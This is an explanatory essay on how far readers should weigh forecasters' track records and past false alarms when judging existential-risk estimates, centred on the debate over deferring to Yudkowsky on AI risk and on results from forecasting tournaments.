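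An author's record matters in proportion to how much the reader hasn't been able to check. Suppose a reader has confirmed everything in an argument except one judgement call, and the conclusion has a probability of 0.9 if the judgement is sound and 0.5 if it isn't. If the reader trusts the author enough to give the judgement a 0.75 chance of being sound, the conclusion has a probability of 0.8. If the author's error elsewhere lowers that chance to 0.54, the probability of the conclusion falls by about 0.08, to 0.72. A claim accepted wholly on trust would have fallen by 0.21, from 0.75 to 0.54.

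Ord's estimates of existential risk are mostly judgement calls, so his record matters a lot to anyone who uses them. Halstead's climate report set out its steps, so a reader could find the problem with its treatment of the moist greenhouse without judging Halstead's reliability. But readers can't easily tell from such a report which mechanisms its author never thought to examine.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

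The best-known dispute of this kind is about Yudkowsky. He helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and spread the concern that advanced AI might wipe out humanity. By 2022 he was publicly saying that AI with the wrong goals was virtually certain to kill everyone.

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022), Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of a percent, which he called extremely high. He did not accuse Yudkowsky of asking for deference, since Yudkowsky had always published his reasons and often warned against it. He was worried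 about newcomers who had become frightened mainly because Yudkowsky in particular was so sure.

He gave six examples, and regarded only the first two as fairly clear-cut.

Until at least 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) to arrive suddenly and "no later than 2010". As Garfinkel reads him, he also expected it to cause human extinction by default. Garfinkel says this belief was a large part of the reason for founding the institute, which at first aimed to build a friendly superintelligence before anyone could misuse nanotechnology.

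In 2001 the institute forecast that its own AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute was also developing a programming language, Flare, that was supposed to solve problems no other language realistically could. Garfinkel knew of no later AI work that had built on the institute's designs from this period, though he admitted he had not read some of them properly.

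The third example comes from a debate with Hanson in 2008. Yudkowsky pictured a small team that finds a few deep insights and, with little computing power, writes an AI able to improve itself. That AI would then transform the world abruptly. Hanson thought that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and accumulated content. Garfinkel judged that the following decade, in which progress depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, had gone more Hanson's way. He also found the reasons offered at the time too weak for such an extreme forecast. One was that the human genome fits into less than a gigabyte. Another was that a small difference in brain design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. (Hanson had his own miss, having praised Cyc, a project to encode common sense by hand that now looks like a dead end.)

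Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of doom from AI at around 50% in the early 2010s, but Garfinkel thought the arguments for AI risk at that time had gaps too large to justify such a figure. They relied on a fast *take-off*, a sudden jump from modest AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI, and many researchers had since moved away from that premise.

The fifth example was Yudkowsky's use of *coherence arguments*. These start from a theorem that anyone whose preferences obey certain consistency rules acts as if maximising some quantity, and they suggest that advanced AI would pursue a goal relentlessly. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had objected that the theorem implies little about how real AI systems will behave, and Garfinkel agreed.

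Last, Garfinkel could find no place where Yudkowsky had acknowledged this record and drawn lessons from it for his current forecasts.

### Should early mistakes count?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that digging up forecasts from 1999 was like criticising someone's high-school essays. On his website, Yudkowsky tells visitors to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Habryka also pointed out that the 2001 forecast was presented as only a guess that depended heavily on funding, and that its range extended to 2020.

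An author who disowns an opinion still made the wrong prediction, but people change, and the simple model can allow for that. Suppose someone who is reliable at twenty has a 0.85 chance of being reliable two decades later, and someone who is unreliable at twenty has a 0.35 chance. The chance that the author is reliable today is then 0.49 if the error was made at twenty, compared with 0.28 if it was recent. Confidence in an untested claim falls from 0.75 to about 0.65 after the early error, which is about half the drop to 0.54 that follows a recent one.

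Garfinkel thought the error should still count for quite a lot in this case. Few twenty-year-olds conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, help found an organisation in response and spend years working on the problem. The belief also closely resembles the author's later one about AI. This is a strong argument, and the comparison with school essays does not answer it.

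Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, gave a better reply. He noted that Yudkowsky's date for nanotechnology was only a few years earlier than that of Eric Drexler, the field's leading authority. He also doubted that Yudkowsky had called extinction a virtual certainty, because the essay referred to "deliberate misuse". Yudkowsky has also said that he worries less about global warming than the average person does, and less about biotechnology than many effective altruists do. Bensinger concluded that the nanotechnology forecast is better evidence that Yudkowsky expects technologies too soon than that he exaggerates their dangers.

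An error shows that something in the author's thinking went wrong, but not what, which is Duhem's problem applied to a person. If Yudkowsky tends to expect inventions too early, readers should distrust his dates, and the danger may still come, but later. If he tends to be too confident in dramatic conclusions of any kind, they should also distrust his "virtually certain". The 2001 forecast fits either explanation. The example of the early AI risk arguments favours the second, but only for people who already agree with Garfinkel that those arguments had serious gaps.

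The last of the six examples did not hold up well. Habryka found a passage in which Yudkowsky mocks "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 predicted superhuman AI by 2020 and a nanotechnological war before 2015. Bensinger cited Yudkowsky's admission that he hadn't foreseen AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. Garfinkel was still right that Yudkowsky had not explained at any length what those errors taught him about forecasting AI.

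### The problem with a chosen list

Garfinkel labelled the examples "cherry-picked" from the start and said a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He thought a selective list was fair because Yudkowsky already had a very high reputation and often drew attention to his own successes. Habryka objected that anyone could write an even more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism.

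If that is true, the list tells readers almost nothing, because they would have seen a similar one whether or not Yudkowsky was reliable. A critic who looks through many claims will find some errors in anybody's work. What matters is how many errors turned up and how many claims the critic looked through. Keeping the earlier error rates of 10% and 60%, and the prior of 0.7, suppose a reader learns only that a critic found at least a certain number of errors:

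| Errors found | Claims searched | Chance that the author is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 20 | 0.67 |
| At least 2 | 20 | 0.59 |
| At least 5 | 20 | 0.09 |
| At least 5 | 100 | 0.69 |

Garfinkel and Habryka disagreed about which row to use. Habryka accepted the first two examples as errors but still believed fast take-off was likely and the coherence arguments were sound. Someone who shares those beliefs can count only two errors, while someone who agrees with Garfinkel counts about five. Nobody had counted how many claims were searched for errors.

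After the discussion, Garfinkel said his list grew out of reading old papers and mailing lists a few years earlier, which gave him the impression that a dramatic, overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. He wrote down the first examples that came to mind, then dropped the claim that they were representative when he realised he couldn't show it. He now thought he should have explained this in the post. He also accepted that the post's central thesis was under-supported, because he had done little to weigh the errors against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights. He said he might remove the coherence example, because Shah and Habryka had shown him a more charitable reading of it.

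He still thought the record suggested "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions". The editors of the newsletter *Future Matters* broadly agreed and expected a more systematic study to support his conclusion, though they found some of the objections to his method plausible. Without such a study, the post shows that Yudkowsky has made serious errors, which is enough to refute anyone who thinks he is uniquely trustworthy but not to show where he ranks among people who think about AI risk.

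### Do big ideas come with errors?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, flatly rejected comparing Yudkowsky with other smart people. In his view, most of them lack a mixed record only because they have never made a big claim. He argued that pioneering work is very different from predicting next year's events, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, put Yudkowsky among the ten people in the world most worth deferring to on these questions. Kokotajlo compared him to the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw the nuclear chain reaction but was wrong about other things.

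Ngo's point amounts to raising the error rates in the simple model. If the questions are so hard that even reliable authors are wrong half the time and unreliable ones 80% of the time, one error lowers the probability that an author is reliable only from 0.7 to 0.59. This helps Yudkowsky's reputation but not his estimate, since nobody should accept a claim of near-certainty because of who made it when even the best thinkers are wrong half the time.

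Garfinkel similarly replied that whether Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker is a separate question from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. The first person to take a theory seriously may have noticed something that others missed, or may have accepted it before the evidence justified doing so. Pioneers can also become attached to their ideas. Garfinkel thought people should usually defer somewhat more to pioneers, but that other evidence can outweigh this.

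Ngo also complained that the post left out Yudkowsky's successes. He thought the largest was that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's position over ten years. Goldman's point about followers applies here, because many of those people learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky's own writing, so their agreement is not a set of independent checks. But not all of them were uncritical followers. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher who thought Yudkowsky badly overconfident, had just published a long list of points on which he and Yudkowsky agreed. His agreement is much stronger evidence than an admirer's, because he was a critic who had examined the arguments in detail.

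### Discounting the number but keeping the ideas

Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but advised correcting for that and still giving weight to the rest of Yudkowsky's outlook. He argued that deference mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously, and that exact probabilities rarely change a decision.

Shah disagreed, because people who allocate money need the numbers. Shah understood Yudkowsky to put the chance of doom from AI at around 99.99%. On that view, work to prevent extinction from engineered pandemics matters in only 1 world in 10,000, since AI kills everyone in the others. Someone who puts the risk from AI below 50% would think the same work matters in more than half of worlds, and so would value it more than 5,000 times as highly.

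Ngo replied that nobody should defer to the raw figure. He gave the example of funding an organisation to support Yudkowsky's research, whose value depends on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are right. Suppose Yudkowsky gives them 90% and Ngo gives them 10%. A funder could halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, then give it 30% of the weight and Ngo's figure 70%. The result is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.2, only twice what the funder would get by ignoring Yudkowsky.

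Ngo's correction is sensible for a claim in the middle of the range, but the figure Shah was discussing is at the extreme. Halving 99.99% gives about 50%, which removes the case for neglecting pandemics. Whether to neglect them therefore depends on the size of the correction for overconfidence, which a track record could help to settle.

Yudkowsky's record is most relevant to his claim that AI is virtually certain to kill everyone. Readers can study his reasons for thinking AI dangerous, and many experts who have done so share some of his concern. The stronger claim depends much more on his own sense of how strong those reasons are and how unlikely a rescue is. A reader who can't reproduce that judgement has to take it on trust, so a history of overconfidence counts fully against it.

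### The Mathematical Olympiad wager

Yudkowsky and Christiano had already begun a fairer test than a list of old errors. They spent part of 2021 debating whether AI would progress in sudden jumps or more smoothly, and they looked for a prediction on which they differed. They settled on one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In February 2022 Christiano recorded their forecasts of whether an AI system would be able to win a gold medal by the 2025 contest. He put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. No money was at stake, but Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit if he won, meaning a likelihood ratio of 2.

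In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI system had solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won. Christiano had also given an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and he did better on that forecast because both systems failed on the sixth problem.

Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had. A reader who had considered the two equally good guides to the future of AI should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no system had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. Both men wrote down their probabilities before anyone knew the result, so neither could choose a flattering example afterwards.

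The medals are evidence about take-off as well as about the forecasters. Christiano had said in advance that losing might move him from a 30% to a 50% chance of a fast take-off, which would make Garfinkel's third example look less like an error. But large companies with vast computing power built the winning systems, not a small team in a basement, so Hanson's side of the 2008 debate still looks better on that point. Neither forecast was about whether advanced AI would kill anyone, so Yudkowsky's win bears on that claim mainly by improving his track record. A single factor of 2 can't justify near-certainty.

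## Do other people's false alarms count against a new warning?

Yudkowsky's old forecasts are relevant to his new ones because he made both. Many people who dismiss warnings about AI instead argue that earlier generations panicked about coffee, trains and overpopulation, and the world survived. Those earlier warnings came from different people and share few premises with warnings about AI, so any doubt that carries over must come from the resemblance between them.

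### The argument from past scares

The most careful recent version of this argument is in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026), by the essayist Ben Landau-Taylor, who considers only widely believed predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. These began after the First World War, when politicians and writers expected new weapons to make the next war the last. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. The Second World War killed around 7% of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. Seven later predictions concerned nuclear explosions, worldwide fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. None of these eight predictions has come true, and the ninth concerns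 AI.

Landau-Taylor also proposes a common cause, which the argument needs. Thinkers describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then conclude that what is possible in principle will happen soon. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the remaining caveats because the public wants such stories. After twenty or thirty years, people lose interest.

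If people become frightened of new technologies whether or not the danger is real, widespread alarm is poor evidence of danger. Suppose 1% of new technologies would be catastrophic, and 90% of those would cause widespread alarm. If 10% of harmless technologies also cause it, alarm raises the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 8.3%. If half of them do, alarm raises it only to 1.8%. So a record of false alarms can remove most of the value of other people's fear as evidence. But the record can't lower the estimate below the original 1%, and it doesn't affect evidence about the technology itself. Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction needs judging on its merits.

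The eight cases also vary, and only five are clear failures. Of the other three, nuclear winter requires a war that nobody has fought, global warming is still under way, and pollution prompted rich countries to pass cleanup laws. Landau-Taylor cites the Canadian smoke of 2017 against nuclear winter because it dissipated faster than models had predicted, but leaves out that the same smoke confirmed self-lofting.

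Laplace's rule of succession is a simple formula for estimating how likely the next prediction of a certain kind is to come true after *n* failures. It assumes no initial idea of how often such predictions come true, and it puts the chance at 1 in (*n* + 2). That is 14% after five failures and 10% after eight, which matches Ord's estimate for AI, the figure the argument is supposed to undermine. Someone who always thought the end of civilisation very unlikely will get a much lower number, but most of the reassurance then comes from that prior rather than the record.

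### The coffee argument

The popular version of this argument often dismisses warnings about AI with a single example, that people once worried about coffee. In 2024, Scott Alexander tried to work out on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, why anyone finds this convincing. Taken literally, it is no better than arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

Alexander first considers two general rules that the coffee example might illustrate, but neither explains why anyone would choose coffee. The first is that technologies seldom go wrong, but people make the same argument with overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. The second is that the world never ends, but the predictions about overpopulation and global cooling were of mass death, which has happened many times, for instance in the Black Death and the Second World War.

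The example proves that warnings can be wrong, but hardly anyone thought otherwise. Alexander admits to having liked a similar argument from the other side, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Rutherford's mistake is only a reason not to be certain that superintelligent AI is impossible.

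The coffee example is better read as a reminder of many other panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. These panics could count against a new warning if false alarms were more common than neglected dangers. But people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, and Alexander doubts that anyone has compared how common the two are, or could.

Finally, the example might be one small piece of evidence among many, in which case its value depends on how the speaker found it. If the speaker went looking for failed warnings, listeners learn only that at least one exists. They would learn a little from a warning drawn at random. For example, if they already knew of 31 warnings, 18 of them true, one more false alarm would lower the share of true ones from 58% to 56%.

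Coffee is a poor example of a false alarm. Rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did organise in them before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. In October 2025 the blogger algon33 made the same point about other warnings that people now laugh at. Mechanical looms did put textile workers out of work, books did reduce the habit of memorising poems, and television did make people worse at reading complex works, though this last claim is the most debatable. algon33 concedes that the benefits were larger and that the worst predictions failed.

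Readers objected that this picks out successes just as the sceptics pick out failures, and that a gradual loss of skills or morals differs from an apocalypse. Both objections are right, but the essay does expose a problem with counting past warnings, because whether a warning succeeded depends on which wording is recorded. The prediction that coffee houses would shelter rebels came true, but the prediction that they would destroy society did not.

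### What happens when people count

Researchers have counted past false alarms several times, with very different results. Green (2011) gathered 71 proposed analogies to concern about climate change for *The Global Warming Alarm*, an unpublished manuscript from a project with the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong. In 26 of them, experts, politicians and the media had supported a forecast that human effects on the environment would cause a catastrophe, and there had been calls for strong action. None of the 26 forecasts was judged accurate. Green therefore predicted that the climate alarm would prove false too.

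The statistician Andrew Gelman had worked for years on radon, a radioactive gas and the subject of one of the 26 cases. Gelman (2013) points out in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* that the project gave the radon warning a score of −1, meaning that the truth was the opposite of the warning. That would mean radon saves lives, whereas the usual view is that it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Gelman's collaborator on the radon research would have scored the warning as accurate. A reader also noticed that none of the 26 cases had received the score for an accurate forecast. The project had asked experts for past cases of "widespread alarm", and I suspect this wording brings false alarms to mind more easily than true ones.

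Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a fairer sample. Edward Lawless had published a list of 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971. Lawless chose them because they were controversial, at a time when the truth about many of them was still unclear. A generation later, Mazur checked how they had turned out. Eighteen of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, according to a review in *Resources* of Mazur's book *True Warnings and False Alarms*.

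Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), started instead with 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They accepted only four as false alarms: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks. Acid rain, for example, had damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States. For another third, the evidence was still unsettled.

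This is partly because of their definition, which counted a case only if a government had acted on the warning and scientists were later at least 67% confident that the danger did not exist. The supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism is a very clear false alarm, but it didn't count because no government regulated the vaccine in response. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier report of the same study had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real.

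| Count | Where the cases came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Suggestions of past "alarms" | 0 of 26 forecasts accurate |
| Mazur | An existing list of controversies | 18 of 31 warnings valid |
| Hansen and Tickner | Critics' lists of false alarms | 4 of 88 confirmed as false alarms |

Hansen and Tickner's sample shows how far to trust critics' lists of false alarms. It doesn't show how often warnings are false, so it can't support their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with neglected dangers.

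Mazur's count is the most useful of the three because it also compares true and false warnings. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared alone were true more often than those that appeared among other scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. This weakens Landau-Taylor's argument, because activists and journalists may exaggerate a true warning as much as a false one. But the count covers only 31 cases, and none of them concerned the end of civilisation. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT, arguably the most influential of them, had neither of the features associated with true warnings, since she was writing as a journalist and a citizen, and other scares were fresh in people's minds.

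Using these counts also requires choosing a *reference class*, a set of past cases to which AI belongs. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that none fits. People have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these tells us whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The essay directs this argument mainly against high estimates of the risk, but it applies equally to low estimates based on old scares, because those also rely on past cases being similar enough to AI.

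### Has anyone cried wolf about AI?

Some people who accuse AI researchers of crying wolf mean that every new technology frightens people. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo said at a *New York Times* conference that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world, but there is little sign that they did. Victorian doctors worried that the shaking of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers wanted overhead electric wires buried after several fatal accidents. Some people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, and one man sued to stop it in 2008. But physicists had studied the danger and agreed that there was none, while AI experts have not agreed that AI poses no danger.

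Others mean that AI researchers have already raised false alarms about AI. At the same event, the journalist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing systems and the world hadn't ended. This charge is more serious because warnings about present and future systems often come from the same people and rest on the same premises.

Failed predictions of AI catastrophe are hard to find. An open request on Twitter for specific examples produced none, though this is only weak evidence because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them sympathised with the researchers. People often cite OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 in 2019, but the company was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not extinction.

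The request did turn up some embarrassing examples. In 2023 a non-profit called The Future Society proposed strict controls on models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations, including a commitment to withdraw any that developers could not prove trustworthy. Companies had already released models above that level. According to one unconfirmed reply, the protest group StopAI once warned of extinction from every model above the same threshold. A threshold that soon looks much too low is a reason to doubt its author's next threshold, although a proposed rule isn't a prediction of disaster, and a precaution against a small risk can be sensible even if nothing happens. A search limited to existing models misses older failures, such as the 2001 forecast by Yudkowsky's institute.

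The deadlines for many current forecasts have not passed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast false before 2043. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the single most likely year for AI with general human-level abilities, but its writers' median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. Yudkowsky now declines to give dates, so he avoids failed forecasts but can't earn credit for accurate ones.

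*Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that people focused on doom should stop and seriously reconsider if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did when the essay appeared in 2025. The essay says it can't define "basically" precisely. As with Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast, even a clear failure on this check would count more against the predicted dates than against the danger.

### When the warning prevents the harm

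A successful warning can look like a false alarm. In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and might fail when 1999 became 2000. They spent years rewriting the software, and governments spent billions. Almost nothing went wrong on 1 January 2000, and the "Y2K bug" became a standard example of needless panic. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the European Environment Agency named it as a possible case of unnecessary precaution to examine in future.

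How much the quiet New Year should lower confidence in the warning about the bug depends on the repairs. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that the bug would have caused widespread failures if left alone. If the repairs had a 95% chance of preventing those failures, the quiet New Year should lower that estimate only to about 49%. If nobody had repaired anything, and a serious bug had only a 5% chance of doing no visible harm, it should lower the estimate to about 5%.

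Sceptics reply that countries which did little about the bug had few problems either. This would be good evidence if those countries had been equally exposed. But some had fewer computers, and many used foreign software that others had already repaired, so they may have done little because not much needed repairing.

People can say "we prevented it" about any failed warning, so the claim needs its own evidence. Engineers could get that evidence for Y2K in advance by setting a computer's clock to one minute before midnight on 31 December 1999 and seeing whether the computer failed. The explanation also fits some of the scares that the Palladium essay lists. The essay treats pollution as a doomsday that never came, but it also describes how wealthy countries required industry to filter its waste in the 1970s and how manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Prevention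 fits the scares about resources running out less well, because metals and fuels became more abundant through ordinary industrial progress.

### Warnings that nobody survives to confirm

Nobody would be left to record an extinction warning that came true, so every list of past extinction warnings contains only failures. Cold Button Issues' *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* concludes that these failures should not reassure us, and that for all we know doomsday preachers may be good at predicting doom.

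The post relies on *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which argues that people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have prevented them from existing. Suppose a huge volcanic eruption has a 0.5 chance of happening in a given period, and humanity would have a 0.1 chance of surviving it. The chance of no eruption is then 0.5, and the chance of an eruption that humanity survives is 0.05. Among the histories in which humanity survives, only 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%, include an eruption. Survivors who took 9% as the true probability would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

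Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors do tend to see fewer eruptions than the real rate would suggest, but survival is itself more likely if the rate is low, and the two effects cancel out.

To check this with the same numbers, suppose someone is unsure whether the chance of an eruption is 0.5 or 0.05, and then learns that humanity has survived a period without one. The table splits that evidence into two parts.

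| | If the chance is 0.5 | If the chance is 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 0.55 | 0.955 | 0.58 |
| No eruption, given survival | 0.91 | 0.995 | 0.91 |
| Both together | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

The last row is the chance of no eruption. Someone who had never heard of the anthropic shadow would use those two numbers and reach the same answer.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow often compare survivors to someone fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, who can't conclude from a catch without small fish that the pond has none. Thomas points out that the size of the holes in this comparison doesn't depend on the fish, whereas humanity's survival depends heavily on how common catastrophes are. A reader of the Cold Button Issues post made the same objection using a coin and a painted tile, and *Against Anthropic Shadow* also finds that the ordinary estimate is probably fine.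 I think these replies are correct, and if so, humanity's survival does count against past predictions of doom.

Like a single quiet century, though, this record is strong evidence only against confident predictions. If each of Landau-Taylor's eight dangers had independently had a 10% chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving all eight would have been 43%. If each had had a 50% chance, the chance of surviving them all would have been 0.4%.

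### How people respond to false alarms

False alarms may make people stop listening to warnings, whether or not they should make people doubt them. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, fears that exaggerated claims about generative AI will lead the public to ignore warnings when AI with general human-level abilities does arrive, as the villagers ignored the boy who cried wolf. Most of the evidence on whether false alarms have this effect comes from weather warnings.

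In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas where different shares of past warnings had been false. They controlled for other differences between the tornadoes. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more. The most likely explanation is that fewer people took shelter, though the study did not observe how people responded to warnings.

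In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested whether false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings. Each night, participants decided whether to pay to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if untreated roads froze. A computer advised them, and its false alarm rate differed between groups. Both very high and very low rates led to worse decisions, while a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved both the decisions and people's willingness to follow the advice.

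JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto later surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). The actual share of a county's warnings that were false did not predict whether residents said they took shelter, and residents had little idea what that share was. Oddly, those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to report taking shelter. Survey answers are weaker evidence than deaths and injuries, so the study doesn't refute Simmons and Sutter, but it makes their explanation less certain.

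People who ignore a warning because earlier ones were false may be making a mistake, even if they remember the record perfectly. Suppose salting a town's roads costs a sixth as much as the damage from an untreated frost. The town should salt whenever the chance of frost is above one in six. If the chance of frost after each warning is one in five, about four out of five warnings will be false, but the town should still act on every one.

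## Do accurate short-term forecasts give better long-term risk estimates?

Goldman's novice can check an expert's short-term predictions but has to hope that skill at these carries over to long-term ones. Researchers can look for evidence that it does by asking the same people for short-term and long-term forecasts, waiting a few years to score the short-term ones, and comparing the long-term forecasts of people who did well with those of people who did badly.

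### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute began the most direct test of this kind in 2022. From June to October, 169 people made forecasts on 172 questions, many of them about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Eighty-nine were experts on subjects relevant to existential risk. The other 80 were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of forecasting events up to two years ahead. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others forecast better.

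According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a few years. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds after months of argument.

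The superforecasters have a proven record, but it covers short periods, which limits it as a reason to side with them on long-term risk. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters were as reliable about events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters were about events 60 days away. A forecast made in 2022 about the end of the century covers more than 28,000 days.

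### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved, including the Olympiad gold that decided Yudkowsky's wager with Christiano.

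| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

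So the participants did not generally overestimate or underestimate how fast technology would advance. In all six of these cases, though, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. Across all questions, the groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

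Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. They did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the trend formula.

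This weakens the case for preferring a 1% estimate of extinction risk to a 6% estimate merely because it came from superforecasters. The AI results favour the experts, but how strongly depends on how many separate tests there were. Treating the four rows of the table as independent and multiplying their likelihood ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1. But AI systems improved on all four tests for much the same reasons, so the rows are closer to a single test. The experts had given these results an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1.

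### What a correlation near zero can show

The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's near-term accuracy with their long-term risk estimates. For every risk, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant. More accurate participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates than less accurate ones. The institute concluded that near-term accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

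That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't show that near-term skill is useless for long-term questions. The institute measured whether people who are accurate in the short term tend to give higher or lower risk estimates, and nobody can yet measure whether their estimates are closer to the truth. Suppose the true risk of some catastrophe is 3%. Half of the accurate forecasters say 2% and half say 4%, while half of the inaccurate ones say 0% and half say 6%. Both groups average 3%, so accuracy and estimated risk are uncorrelated, yet the accurate forecasters' estimates are much more useful because each is off by one percentage point instead of three.

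Thirty-eight questions are also too few to show who is skilled. Imagine a contest about events that are all as unpredictable as a coin toss. One forecaster always gives the correct 50%, while a rival says 40% or 60% at random. The judges use the *Brier score*, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. The rival would still win about 31% of contests with 38 questions, 14% of those with 100, and 2% of those with 400. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) also found in simulations that 100 questions were too few to distinguish differences in long-term accuracy from luck.

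A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out, which would leave about 110 people. With so few people, a true correlation of up to about 0.19 in either direction could easily show up as zero. If luck made the scores so noisy that people's scores on two sets of 38 questions would correlate at only 0.25, the correlation between real skill and long-term beliefs could be twice as large, or nearly 0.4.

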